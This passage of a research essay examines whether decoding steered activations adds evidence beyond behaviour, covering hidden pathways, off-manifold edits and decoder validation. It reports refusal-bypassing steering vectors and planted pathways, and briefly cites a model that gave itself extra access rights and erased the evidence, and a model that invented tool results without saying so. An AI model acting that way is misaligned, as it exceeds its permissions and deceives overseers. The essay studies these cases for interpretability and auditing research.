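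They then took the closest token at each position anyway. In most cases this returned the original prompt exactly, and in the rest the recovered prompt differed from the original at only a few positions. The model answered these recovered prompts as it does without steering. Stronger steering didn't bring other tokens any closer.

This is the language-model version of the red car at 45%. A decoder that returned the closest prompt would show little or no difference, even though the edit had made the model answer a request it normally refuses. A researcher might then conclude that the edit hadn't changed what the activation encodes, when in fact no prompt could express the change.

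At the edited layer, each steered activation is the original activation plus the steering vector, so its distance from the original is the length of that vector. The experiment shows that other tokens in the same position usually aren't closer to the steered activation than the original token is. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so a longer prompt could in principle come closer.

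To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. They compared the resulting activations with the steered ones at the same request and answer tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, the distance grew as they added examples, even though 32 or 64 examples often stopped the model from refusing. In the other models, the distance grew only slightly. They conclude that the examples and the steering vector produce similar behaviour by different means.

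That may be right, but total distance is a poor test of it, because a long prefix changes an activation in many ways. Suppose the original activation is (0, 0), steering moves it to (1, 0), and the examples instead move it to (1, 5). The examples have reproduced the whole steering vector, but the distance to the steered activation has grown from 1 to 5. Measuring how far the examples moved the activation along the steering vector would show whether they had reproduced it.

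Different activations can also lead to the same text. When Mishra and colleagues told Llama-3.2-1B to copy a steered answer, it did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. In another test, they made models begin their answers with "Here". This raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-1B answered from 16% to 96%, compared with 98% for steering. On a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist such edits, the same opening had a success rate of 0%, compared with 91% for steering. So simple text can produce the steered behaviour only in some cases, and the theorem doesn't distinguish them from the others.

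An edit can also imitate a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had models answer under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, then computed activations for the same answer with and without that instruction. The difference was large at some tokens and almost absent at others. An ordinary steering vector has the same strength everywhere, so it can't reproduce this pattern. Their own edit lets the strength depend on the activation h:

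h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

The method trains w, b and the direction z to bring the edited activations close to those that the instruction produces. Versions of this edit outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. Such edits should also be easier to decode, since they stay closer to activations that a real prompt produces. However, for some behaviours, training for the desired text worked better than matching the activations, so the most effective edit isn't always the one closest to what a real prompt would produce.

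### Changes that later layers ignore

Copying part of one activation into another also tends to produce an activation outside the natural set. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge. They also prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, any allowed first number can go with any allowed second number, which is not the case when the numbers are correlated.

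Grant and colleagues also measured edits to Llama-based models using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of activations has to move to become the other. They tested mean-difference edits, reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of an activation to exchange between two inputs so that the output changes as intended. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than the baseline for natural activations.

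Leaving the natural set doesn't necessarily matter. Let ψ stand for the rest of the model and X for a set of activations. The behavioural null space contains every change v that never affects the output:

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

If ψ(h) = 2h₁, for instance, any change to h₂ is in the null space. Grant and colleagues call such a change harmless for claims about the model's overall computation. It can still matter for claims about what happens inside ψ, and it would also be wrong to claim that the edit changed nothing else in the activation.

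Decoding complicates this because the decoder has its own null space, which may differ from the target model's. Changing the second number may give the decoded image a different background, even though that number has no effect on the target model. Changing a number that the target model does use may leave the decoded image the same. The image can therefore look alarming when the model's behaviour is unaffected, or reassuring when it has changed.

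### Changes that open a hidden pathway

An edit can also activate a part of the network that stays inactive for natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The diagonal edit near the beginning, which produced the right output through a number that real inputs never changed, was a simple case. Their own example shows that an ordinary mean-difference vector can do the same. A small network receives four numbers and computes three units:

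u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

If the units add up to more than zero, the network chooses class A. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the edit adds it to the activations of class B:

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
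| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited activations now count as class A, so the edit appears to work in both cases. But the first counts as class A only because of u₃, which is zero for every natural activation. This case therefore doesn't show that the network normally recognizes class A through u₃.

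Decoding wouldn't resolve this. The first edited activation is the same distance, 0.87, from the two class A activations and the class B activation it came from. A decoder that returned the closest natural input could therefore return any of the three inputs, and none of them would activate u₃.

The same edit can have a delayed effect. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number that represents context to the network. Without the edit, the network assigns a class B input to class C only when the context number exceeds 1.25. The edit lowers that threshold to 0.75. A researcher who tested the edit at a context value of 0.5 would see the intended class A, but at 1 the network would output C. Finding every such case would require testing every context.

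### Can distance detect the harmful cases?

Grant and colleagues didn't find a general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. In a real model, researchers usually don't know whether a successful edit used the model's own mechanism, so they can't measure how accurate a detector is. To get around this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and tested detectors on 1,405,500 edits.

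Each planted unit responds only when a certain combination of numbers in a later layer exceeds the highest value found for any benchmark prompt. The pathways therefore have no effect on those prompts without an edit. When an edit succeeds, Liu and Chen switch off the planted units and run the model again. If the decision reverses, the edit succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

The simplest detector measures how far the edited activation is from the nearest natural one. Another limits what happens afterwards. It keeps each neuron in the later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and records how much of the decision disappears:

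HPC = (margin before − margin with limits) / typical natural margin

Negative values of hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) count as zero. For example, HPC is 1 if an edit gives "she" a lead of 4 over "he", the limits reduce that lead to 1, and a typical natural lead is 3. A variant first moves each later layer's activation onto the flat surface that best fits its natural neighbours.

The table shows results for a task in which the edit should change a pronoun. Each score is the chance that the detector ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the first three rows, the pathway pushes 64 neurons and can take them outside their natural ranges. In the other rows, it affects 128 neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unnatural.

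| | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range: distance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Out of range: limits | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Out of range: surface, then limits | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| In range: distance | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| In range: limits | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| In range: surface, then limits | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

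Distance is worse than guessing in every column, because the successes that relied on planted pathways were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. On the other task, choosing between "is" and "are", distance never scored above 0.62. When the test also included unsuccessful edits, distance did better at finding edits that depended mainly on planted pathways, scoring from 0.53 to 0.84.

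Distance alone therefore can't prove whether an edit works in the normal way. In a separate artificial test, distance measures that caught 90% of harmful cases also flagged 93 to 100% of changes in the null space. HPC flagged none of the null-space changes, because they don't affect later layers and so there is nothing to limit.

Edits trained to produce the right output are particularly likely to use these pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with out-of-range pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted units, because these were an easier way to get the right output than the model's own mechanism.

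These pathways are artificial, so the benchmark can't show how common natural ones are. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard edits had an HPC above 1. This is only partly reassuring about ordinary steering, because the same test caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes with planted out-of-range pathways but at most 2.6% with in-range ones. The one exception among unmodified models came when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had found before and the main directions in which activations vary. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the remaining successes on the "is" or "are" task then exceeded the threshold. Without a planted pathway to switch off, nobody can confirm that these successes used a wrong mechanism, and later layers may have compensated for these restrictions.

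### Keeping the edit near natural activations

If a decoder can't be trusted with an unnatural activation, one solution is to make the activation more natural before using it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from Llama models. Image diffusion models can turn an unrealistic picture into a realistic one by adding noise and then removing it. Luo and colleagues do the same with an edited activation:

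z = 0.5·h′ + 0.5·noise

The diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps, and Llama continues from the result. More noise gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the edit. In one example, steering Llama-8B towards scientific testing methods made it repeat a phrase about determining a method. With the correction, it wrote a coherent sentence about official testing methods. Across several tests, steering had a stronger effect with the correction than without it at the same level of fluency. The correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than an average activation.

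The diffusion model is an imperfect guide to which activations are natural. Luo and colleagues compared its samples with real Llama-8B activations using a Fréchet distance, the same type of measure as FID. The distance was 5.9, versus 6.9 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and 2.6 between two sets of real activations. The correction also changes unedited activations. Applying it to activations from ordinary text raised the base model's prediction loss by 0.05, versus 0.20 for the sparse autoencoder. The diffusion model also processes each token separately, so it can't detect whether activations at neighbouring positions fit together.

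A researcher who corrects an activation before decoding it also needs to run the target model on the corrected version. On the colour circle, if (1.2, 1.6) is corrected to (0.6, 0.8), the picture of a yellow car is accurate only if the later layers also receive (0.6, 0.8). Correcting only the decoder's copy hides the part of the edit that the researcher needs to know about. Correcting (0.1, 0) would move it back to (1, 0) and undo the edit.

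Another approach is to move the activation along a path that stays within the natural set. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, which form a loop. Then they moved the activation from one day to another, either in a straight line or along the curve.

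The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but on the straight line the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, much as the car jumped from red to cyan. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the answer probabilities strayed from natural ones over the whole route, and the total was 0.93 for the straight line and 0.34 for the curve. Months, letters and ages gave similar results, and on average the curve was 2.8 times better.

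They also tried this on a small video model that predicts the next frame of a scene with a car in a valley. They moved the encoder's activation from one car position to another, along either a straight line or a curve. Midway along the straight line, the predicted frames showed a car that was blurred or had no clear position, and then the car jumped to its destination. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. The model draws the frames itself, so a separate decoder can't have caused the blur.

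Steering along a curve requires a concept whose values have a known arrangement, and enough labelled inputs to find the curve. The curve also runs through averages of activations, which real inputs don't necessarily produce. In the network with three units, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero for this average, so the network doesn't classify it as class A.

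Researchers can also train an edit with a penalty on unnatural activations in later layers. Liu and Chen tried this with DAS on GPT-2 and the pronoun task. The share of successes that depended mainly on out-of-range pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from using the model's normal mechanism, at least 92% of its successes still depended on the planted pathways. The penalty can steer training toward a normal mechanism rather than a hidden one, but it doesn't help much when the normal one isn't available.

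### Measuring the distance before decoding

Distance can show whether an edited activation resembles the decoder's training data, but not whether the edit uses the right mechanism. The best reference is therefore a sample of the activations on which the decoder trained, from the same layer and type of token position as the edit. The researcher also needs a second sample of natural activations that aren't in the reference, because in a space with thousands of dimensions even natural activations can be far from their nearest neighbours. If 95% of the second sample lies within 0.3 of the reference and the edited activation is 1.0 away, the edited activation is unlike those the decoder trained on.

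Distance to the nearest neighbour depends partly on how dense the sample is. Grant and colleagues also use a measure that allows for gaps:

d(h′) = ‖(I − P)(h′ − x)‖

Here x is a natural activation close to h′, I leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps only the directions in which the neighbours of x mainly vary. On the colour circle, the neighbours of (0.6, 0.8) vary along (−0.8, 0.6). The edited activation (1.2, 1.6) differs from (0.6, 0.8) by (0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to that direction. The distance is therefore 1, the length of the lost part. A small step along the circle would give a distance close to zero, even if the sample contained no car of that colour.

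If the decoder returns an input, re-encoding that input gives a similar estimate, but the estimate includes the decoder's own errors. Reconstructing the unedited activation in the same way shows how large those errors usually are.

If the distance is large, the researcher can test whether the lost part matters by replacing the edited activation with the closest natural one and running the target model again. If the new behaviour remains, it doesn't depend on the lost part, and the decoded input is a reasonable guide to what caused it. If it disappears, the decoding has left out something the behaviour depends on. For the steered prompts of Mishra and colleagues, the closest prompt was nearly always the original one, and the model went back to its usual answer.

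## Whether decoding adds evidence beyond behaviour

Suppose an edit makes a model write "she" instead of "he", and the decoded biography describes a woman. Both results suggest that the activation now encodes a woman, but the biography adds little evidence beyond the pronoun if the decoder tends to be wrong in the same cases as the behavioural test.

### How much a second test adds

A result supports a claim if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Let C be the encoding claim, B the intended change in behaviour and D the intended change in the decoding. Bayes' theorem then gives

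odds(C | B, D) = odds(C) × [P(B | C) / P(B | not C)] × [P(D | B, C) / P(D | B, not C)]

The last ratio measures what decoding adds to the behavioural result. Among edits that already produce "she", it is how many times more likely the decoder is to show a woman if the activation encodes one than if it doesn't.

With even odds at the start, a ratio of 4 from behaviour and a ratio of 5 from decoding, the odds become 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. If shared errors cut the decoding ratio to 1.5, the odds are only 6 to 1, or 86%. These invented counts for 200 edits show where the difference comes from:

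| | Claim true | Claim false | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 |
| Behaviour changes as intended | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
| Decoding does too, separate errors | 60 | 3 | 20 to 1 |
| Decoding does too, shared errors | 60 | 10 | 6 to 1 |

The decoder confirms three quarters of the 80 true claims whether its errors are separate from the behavioural test's or shared with them. It also confirms 15% of the 20 false claims if the errors are separate and half of them if the errors are shared. The shared-error figure is higher because whatever made the behavioural test wrong often made the decoder wrong too. Two good tests should agree on true claims, so a high correlation between decoding and behaviour doesn't show that decoding is redundant.

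How much evidence decoding adds beyond behaviour also depends on the claim. It adds none for claims about the model's output, but it may supply most of the evidence about side effects.

Some decoders succeed so easily that their success is not evidence that the activations contain the decoded information. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small networks to predict the right answers to simple questions from a language model's activations. For the colour of an object, the right answer was among the network's top ten guesses 82–88% of the time. But networks trained on the same activations with the answers shuffled between objects scored 88–99%, because there are so few common colours, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. For the first letter of a word in one Gemma model, the rates were 91% with the right answers and 35% with shuffled ones, a ratio of about 2.6.

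### Where shared errors come from

The most direct source is using the same labelled examples for the steering vector and the decoder. In the extreme case they are the same direction. A linear probe scores an activation h by the dot product w·h, and if someone steers with αw, the new score is

w·(h + αw) = w·h + α‖w‖²

Adding α times a linear probe's weight vector w to an activation raises the probe's score by α‖w‖², whatever w represents. If the labelled test prompts differ from ordinary prompts mainly in their formatting, the edit adds formatting but still raises the probe's score for awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* steers along its own probe directions but avoids this problem by having another model judge the steered models' output.

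Separate examples don't help if they have the same flaw. For example, two samples of biographies from one website will both contain more female nurses than male ones. A decoder can also have the same stereotype as the target model, even if they share no labelled data, because both learned from similar text.

NLAs and activation oracles are more closely tied to the target model because they start as copies of it. If the target model tends to continue "she" with "nurse", the copy may do the same. Behaviour and decoding would then both suggest a change of profession, even if the edit had changed only gender.

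A decoder from another model family should have more independent errors, but it may not work. Li and colleagues trained verbalizers to answer factual questions from Llama-3.1-8B's activations. A verbalizer based on Llama answered over 60% correctly on average, while one based on Ministral-8B answered about 8% correctly. Image decoders seem easier to cross-check. Neukirch and colleagues had each of three classifiers judge pictures decoded from the others' activations and got good results, though all three were trained on ImageNet.

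Selection can also destroy independence. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of an edit and reports the one with the most convincing decoded picture. If each version has a 15% chance of looking right when the claim is false, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96

A single decoding had a likelihood ratio of 5, but the best of 20 decodings had one barely above 1. Researchers can avoid this drop by choosing a version of the edit based on behaviour, then decoding it only once, on new inputs.

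Estimating any of these ratios requires comparison edits for which the claim is false, and these are harder to make than they seem. One option is to build a steering vector from the same pairs of examples but flip the sign of each pair's difference at random. *SteerCheck* (2026) measures how closely such a comparison vector still aligns with the target direction. The remaining alignment can be large. Suppose each difference is the target direction v plus unrelated noise of the same length. Averaging n differences with random signs shrinks both parts by a factor of about √n, so using more pairs doesn't reduce v relative to the noise. The comparison vector, rescaled to the original length, has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with either v or −v more than half of the time. Flipping exactly half of the signs avoids this problem because the copies of v cancel.

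### Using each method to validate the other

Researchers have used steering to test decoders. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards awareness of being tested, the NLA descriptions mentioned tests more often, and they took this as support for the NLA. It would be circular to then use the NLA to confirm that a steering vector changes awareness, because that support already assumes the steering worked.

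*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers two explanations for why the verbalizer's descriptions mention tests more often after steering. The steering vector may add awareness of being tested, which the verbalizer reports. Or it may add a sense that the prompt looks artificial, and the verbalizer describes artificial prompts as tests. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against a third possibility, that the verbalizer is insensitive to the edit. Agreement between two unvalidated methods shows that they respond to something in common, but doesn't identify what it is.

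To break the circle, researchers need a fact that neither the steering vector nor the decoder determines. There are several ways to get one.

The arithmetic used in an edit can determine the expected answer. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations for Greece, Baghdad and Athens, the right answer was Iraq, regardless of the verbalizer's output. Researchers can also build a known fact into the model, as Liu and Chen did with pathways they could switch off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA on a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Auditing agents with the NLA found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

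A change to the prompt can also supply the fact. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. A judge had to infer this influence from an NLA description alone. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 steps of NLA training, and none of the changes to the training method clearly helped.

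Researchers can sometimes check a decoded description against a record that the decoder did not produce. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language.

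Comparison with a steering vector made without the decoder is a weaker safeguard. Vitenko compares the vector from edited NLA descriptions with an ordinary difference-of-means vector. This removes the decoder from one side of the comparison, but any bias in the choice of examples remains.

Bazzani and Mossing injected their 58 test concepts at layer 12 because steering was most coherent and effective there. Their results therefore measure how well the verbalizer detects edits of a kind that steers behaviour effectively. It may detect fewer of the edits that leave behaviour unchanged, and researchers would need it most for those.

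*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that independent checks are available where they are least needed. Researchers can check a claim about ordinary behaviour, but they have no known answer against which to check a claim about a hidden goal in a production model. This is a real limit, but the checks are still useful. A decoder that has detected many planted goals is more credible on an unknown one, provided that planted goals aren't much easier to detect. For awareness of being tested, researchers could also use prompts that separate this awareness from the artificial look of a prompt. Some would look artificial but contain good evidence of coming from a real user, and others would look natural but reveal that they are tests. If the descriptions follow the look of the prompt, the verbalizer is probably detecting artificiality.

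### The same answer from a different computation

Even a well-validated decoder shows only what an activation contains, and the model may reach the intended answer without using that content. In their bit-flipping experiment, Shih and colleagues tested whether models use an edited value. They call the part of the activation that holds this value a register.

The flipped bit is a hidden part of the state that depends on the order of the moves. At the token for this bit, the edit is

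h' = h + P(μ_new − μ_old)

Here μ_old and μ_new are the average activations for the original state and the state with the bit flipped. P keeps only the 16 directions that best separate the two values of the bit. After this edit, the next state followed from the flipped bit 80% and 91% of the time in the two versions of the task.

An edit that changes a model's output could still be only a push towards a particular answer. Suppose a state is 0 or 1, and one move keeps it while another flips it. An edit is meant to change the state from 0 to 1. If the model computes from the edited state, it should output 1 after the move that keeps the state and 0 after the move that flips it. If the edit only pushes the model towards the answer 1, the model will output 1 after both moves.

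Shih and colleagues kept the edited state the same and changed the next move. The model's answers matched the actual move more often than the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in one version and 68 in the other. If the edit had supplied a fixed answer, the difference would have been about zero. They also copied in an activation from a real passage that contained the flipped state but continued with a different next state. The model's answers matched the current move 80% and 90% of the time, and the copied passage's continuation 20% and 10%.

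The effect also lasted. When the model wrote its own series of states without mistakes before the edit, its final answer followed the edited state 72% and 85% of the time. In one version, disabling a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect, so the researchers also know how later layers read the bit.

The second half of the study concerns function vectors, which are steering vectors built from prompts that demonstrate a task. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Their prompts contained ten examples with shuffled answers, so they no longer demonstrated the task. Adding a function vector can restore the right answer, and the question is whether it does so by recreating the activation a correct prompt would produce.

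Decoding doesn't seem to add evidence beyond behaviour. The table gives the average gain in the right answer's log probability relative to a wrong one, as a percentage of the gain from inserting the correct prompt's final-token activations at the chosen layer and every later one. That insertion produced the right answer for all 64 test prompts.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
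| Function vector, as long as the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Another task's function vector, same length as the first | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same length as the first | 18% | −32% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for correct and shuffled prompts. When scaled to that typical length, they had almost no effect. The correct prompt's own activation also had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one, so Qwen's right answer is poor evidence that the intended vector represents the past tense. Llama's response was much more specific to the intended vector, but it still required an unnaturally large edit.

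Shih and colleagues also added each vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, so the model hadn't quickly turned it into a separate, lasting internal state.

These experiments cover one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The models may normally do the task across several layers or tokens. But the experiments show why agreement between decoding and behaviour can be misleading. A decoder might correctly find "past tense" in the edited activation, and the model might produce past tenses, even if the edit hasn't recreated how the model normally does the task.

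### Why a decoded state needs a test of later use

Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. Shih and colleagues' comparison models, which had not learned to write down intermediate states, are a clear example. A linear classifier could still read the hidden bit perfectly from the activation, because the bit was the token at that position, but flipping the bit left accuracy on the next state at chance.

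Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a truth probe reads with the features that affect the model's answer. They told Gemma-2-9B to give false answers to true-or-false questions. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features once by how closely they matched the direction of an existing truth probe, and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

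Removing the features on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But the probe's reading shifted much more when the probe-only features were removed (by 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared ones). Judging these edits by the decoder would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order. The gap in behaviour was smaller when the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%, so the probe-only features did have some effect on the answers.

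A decoder can also detect information that is related to what the researcher wants to measure but different from it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies models that mention several candidate answers while reasoning. Replacing the activation just before one candidate with the activation from just before another often changed which candidate the model mentioned next. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the edit. A decoder that finds an answer in such an activation may therefore be detecting the candidate the model is about to mention rather than its final answer.

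How strongly decodable information influences predictions varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations such as "a dog is an animal" are linearly decodable in all four models it tests, but that the decoded directions often only weakly influenced Qwen3-14B's predictions.

Most concepts have no known update rule, but researchers can imitate the test with changed moves by asking questions that use the concept in different ways. After an edit that should turn a male runner into a female one, they could ask whether the runner may enter the women's race, and then the men's race. If the edit really changed the runner's gender, the model should answer "yes" and then "no". If it only pushed the model towards "yes", the second answer would be wrong, and if it only pushed the model towards "she", neither answer may change.

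*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a similar case from earlier work. A Claude model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". When researchers replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". A further test would be to make the same edit and ask for the state's largest city, because an edit that only promoted the word "Sacramento" shouldn't lead to "Los Angeles".

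### Four combinations of decoding and behaviour

The 200 invented edits also illustrate how strongly each combination of behavioural and decoding results supports a claim. If the decoder's errors are independent of the behavioural test's, the decoded output shows the intended change for 75% of true claims and 15% of false ones, whether or not behaviour changes.

| Changes as intended | True : false | Possible causes | Next test |
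|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 : 3 | The claim is true; shared errors; an unusual mechanism | Questions that use the concept in different ways |
| Behaviour only | 20 : 17 | The decoder misses the change; the edit pushes the output directly | A stronger decoder and a planted change |
| Decoding only | 15 : 12 | Later layers ignore or undo the change; the decoder invents it; the behavioural test is too weak | An edit at the same place that is known to work |
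| Neither | 5 : 68 | The edit is too weak or in the wrong place; the code doesn't work | A stronger edit and a check of the code |

When the two tests disagree, the odds that the claim is true stay close to even, so this is when a researcher most needs the next test.

The best result is that both the behaviour and the decoded picture change, but shared errors would raise the number of false claims in this row from 3 to 10. A hidden pathway can also produce the intended behaviour while the decoded picture looks right. A second decoder helps against shared errors, but only a test of later use can show whether the model computes from the new value.

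Nadaf's main experiment found more cases where steering worked and decoding failed than the reverse. It tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each of the 72 combinations, Nadaf checked whether steering with a function vector could produce the right answer, and whether the model's own output layer could decode that answer from an earlier, unedited activation. Both worked in 58 cases, only steering in ten, only decoding in three, and neither in one. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, but decoding placed it in the top ten outputs for at most 6% of countries.

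A weak decoder explains half of these gaps. The small networks found the answer in five of the ten cases, even after accounting for their accuracy with shuffled answers, but no decoder found it in the other five. The threshold for success was low, at 10% accuracy for both steering and decoding.

These decoders read unedited activations, so the counts don't directly show what steering changes. Nadaf also applied the output-layer readout after steering. For Llama's capitals, the rate still didn't exceed 8% at any layer. For object colours in one Mistral model, it rose from 1% to 92%. Both edits worked, but a researcher using this readout would place them in different rows of the table. The steering vector in Llama may start a computation without encoding the answer in a form the output layer can read.

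If an edit changes the decoding but not the model's behaviour, a researcher should look for smaller effects before concluding that the model ignores the change. For example, if an edit raises the probability of "she" from 5% to 40%, the model may still write "he" every time. The edited information may also affect behaviour only on other prompts.

A failed edit is informative only if the same kind of edit can succeed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tests this before interpreting a steering experiment, by checking whether steering just before the final answer changes that answer. Steering changed the answer in none of 400 cases, so the paper draws no conclusion from the experiment about whether the model uses the decoded answer.

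If neither the decoded output nor the behaviour changes, that counts heavily against the claim that this particular edit wrote the concept into the activation. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model represents the concept at all, because the edit may be at the wrong layer or the model may be unable to do the task.

### The case for testing only causal use

One argument for relying on behaviour is that people who deploy an edited model care about what it will do. If no later computation uses a decoded change, that change can't affect anyone. A behavioural test also runs the actual model, while a decoder adds a second model with its own errors. Researchers can also test an explanation of a state by intervening on that state, and the explanation's prediction can fail however convincing the explanation sounds.

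Existing decoders also haven't predicted causes well. Besides the weak results on misleading hints, Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others, which tested whether several methods that read activations, including NLAs, could predict how changing the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. None of the methods predicted this better than reading the transcript did.

Researchers can show that a model doesn't use a change on the prompts they tried, but they can't show that it never does, because they can't try every prompt and an edit that does nothing in one context can change the answer in another. Causal use may be the only thing that should count as an effect, but that standard doesn't help researchers choose which effects to test for.

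### The case for decoding what nobody thought to test

Decoding can suggest those tests. A researcher who edits gender may not think to ask about nursing certificates, but will notice one in a decoded biography. Class labels will also not show that an edit to an image classifier has replaced the sky behind a bird.

Decoding can also reveal something that isn't apparent from normal-looking output. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", though nothing in the answers themselves indicated that they were made up. The findings varied too much between training runs to compare NLAs.

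They also describe an investigation of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found a way to give itself more access rights and then removed the evidence. The decoded descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The model's behaviour had already shown what it did, and decoding added a claim about why, which is much harder to check.

A decoder can help researchers choose which side effects to test even if it isn't very reliable. Suppose that 1 in 100 conceivable side effects of an edit is real, and that a researcher has time to test 50. Testing 50 at random would find one real side effect in every two studies, on average. If the researcher tests only changes that appear in the decoding, and the likelihood ratio is 5, the odds for each rise from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5%, and the 50 tests would find two or three on average. Most of the suspected side effects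 still wouldn't be real, so the decoding alone wouldn't justify reporting any of them. With a ratio of 1.5, the tests would find fewer than one on average, and the decoder would hardly be worth training.
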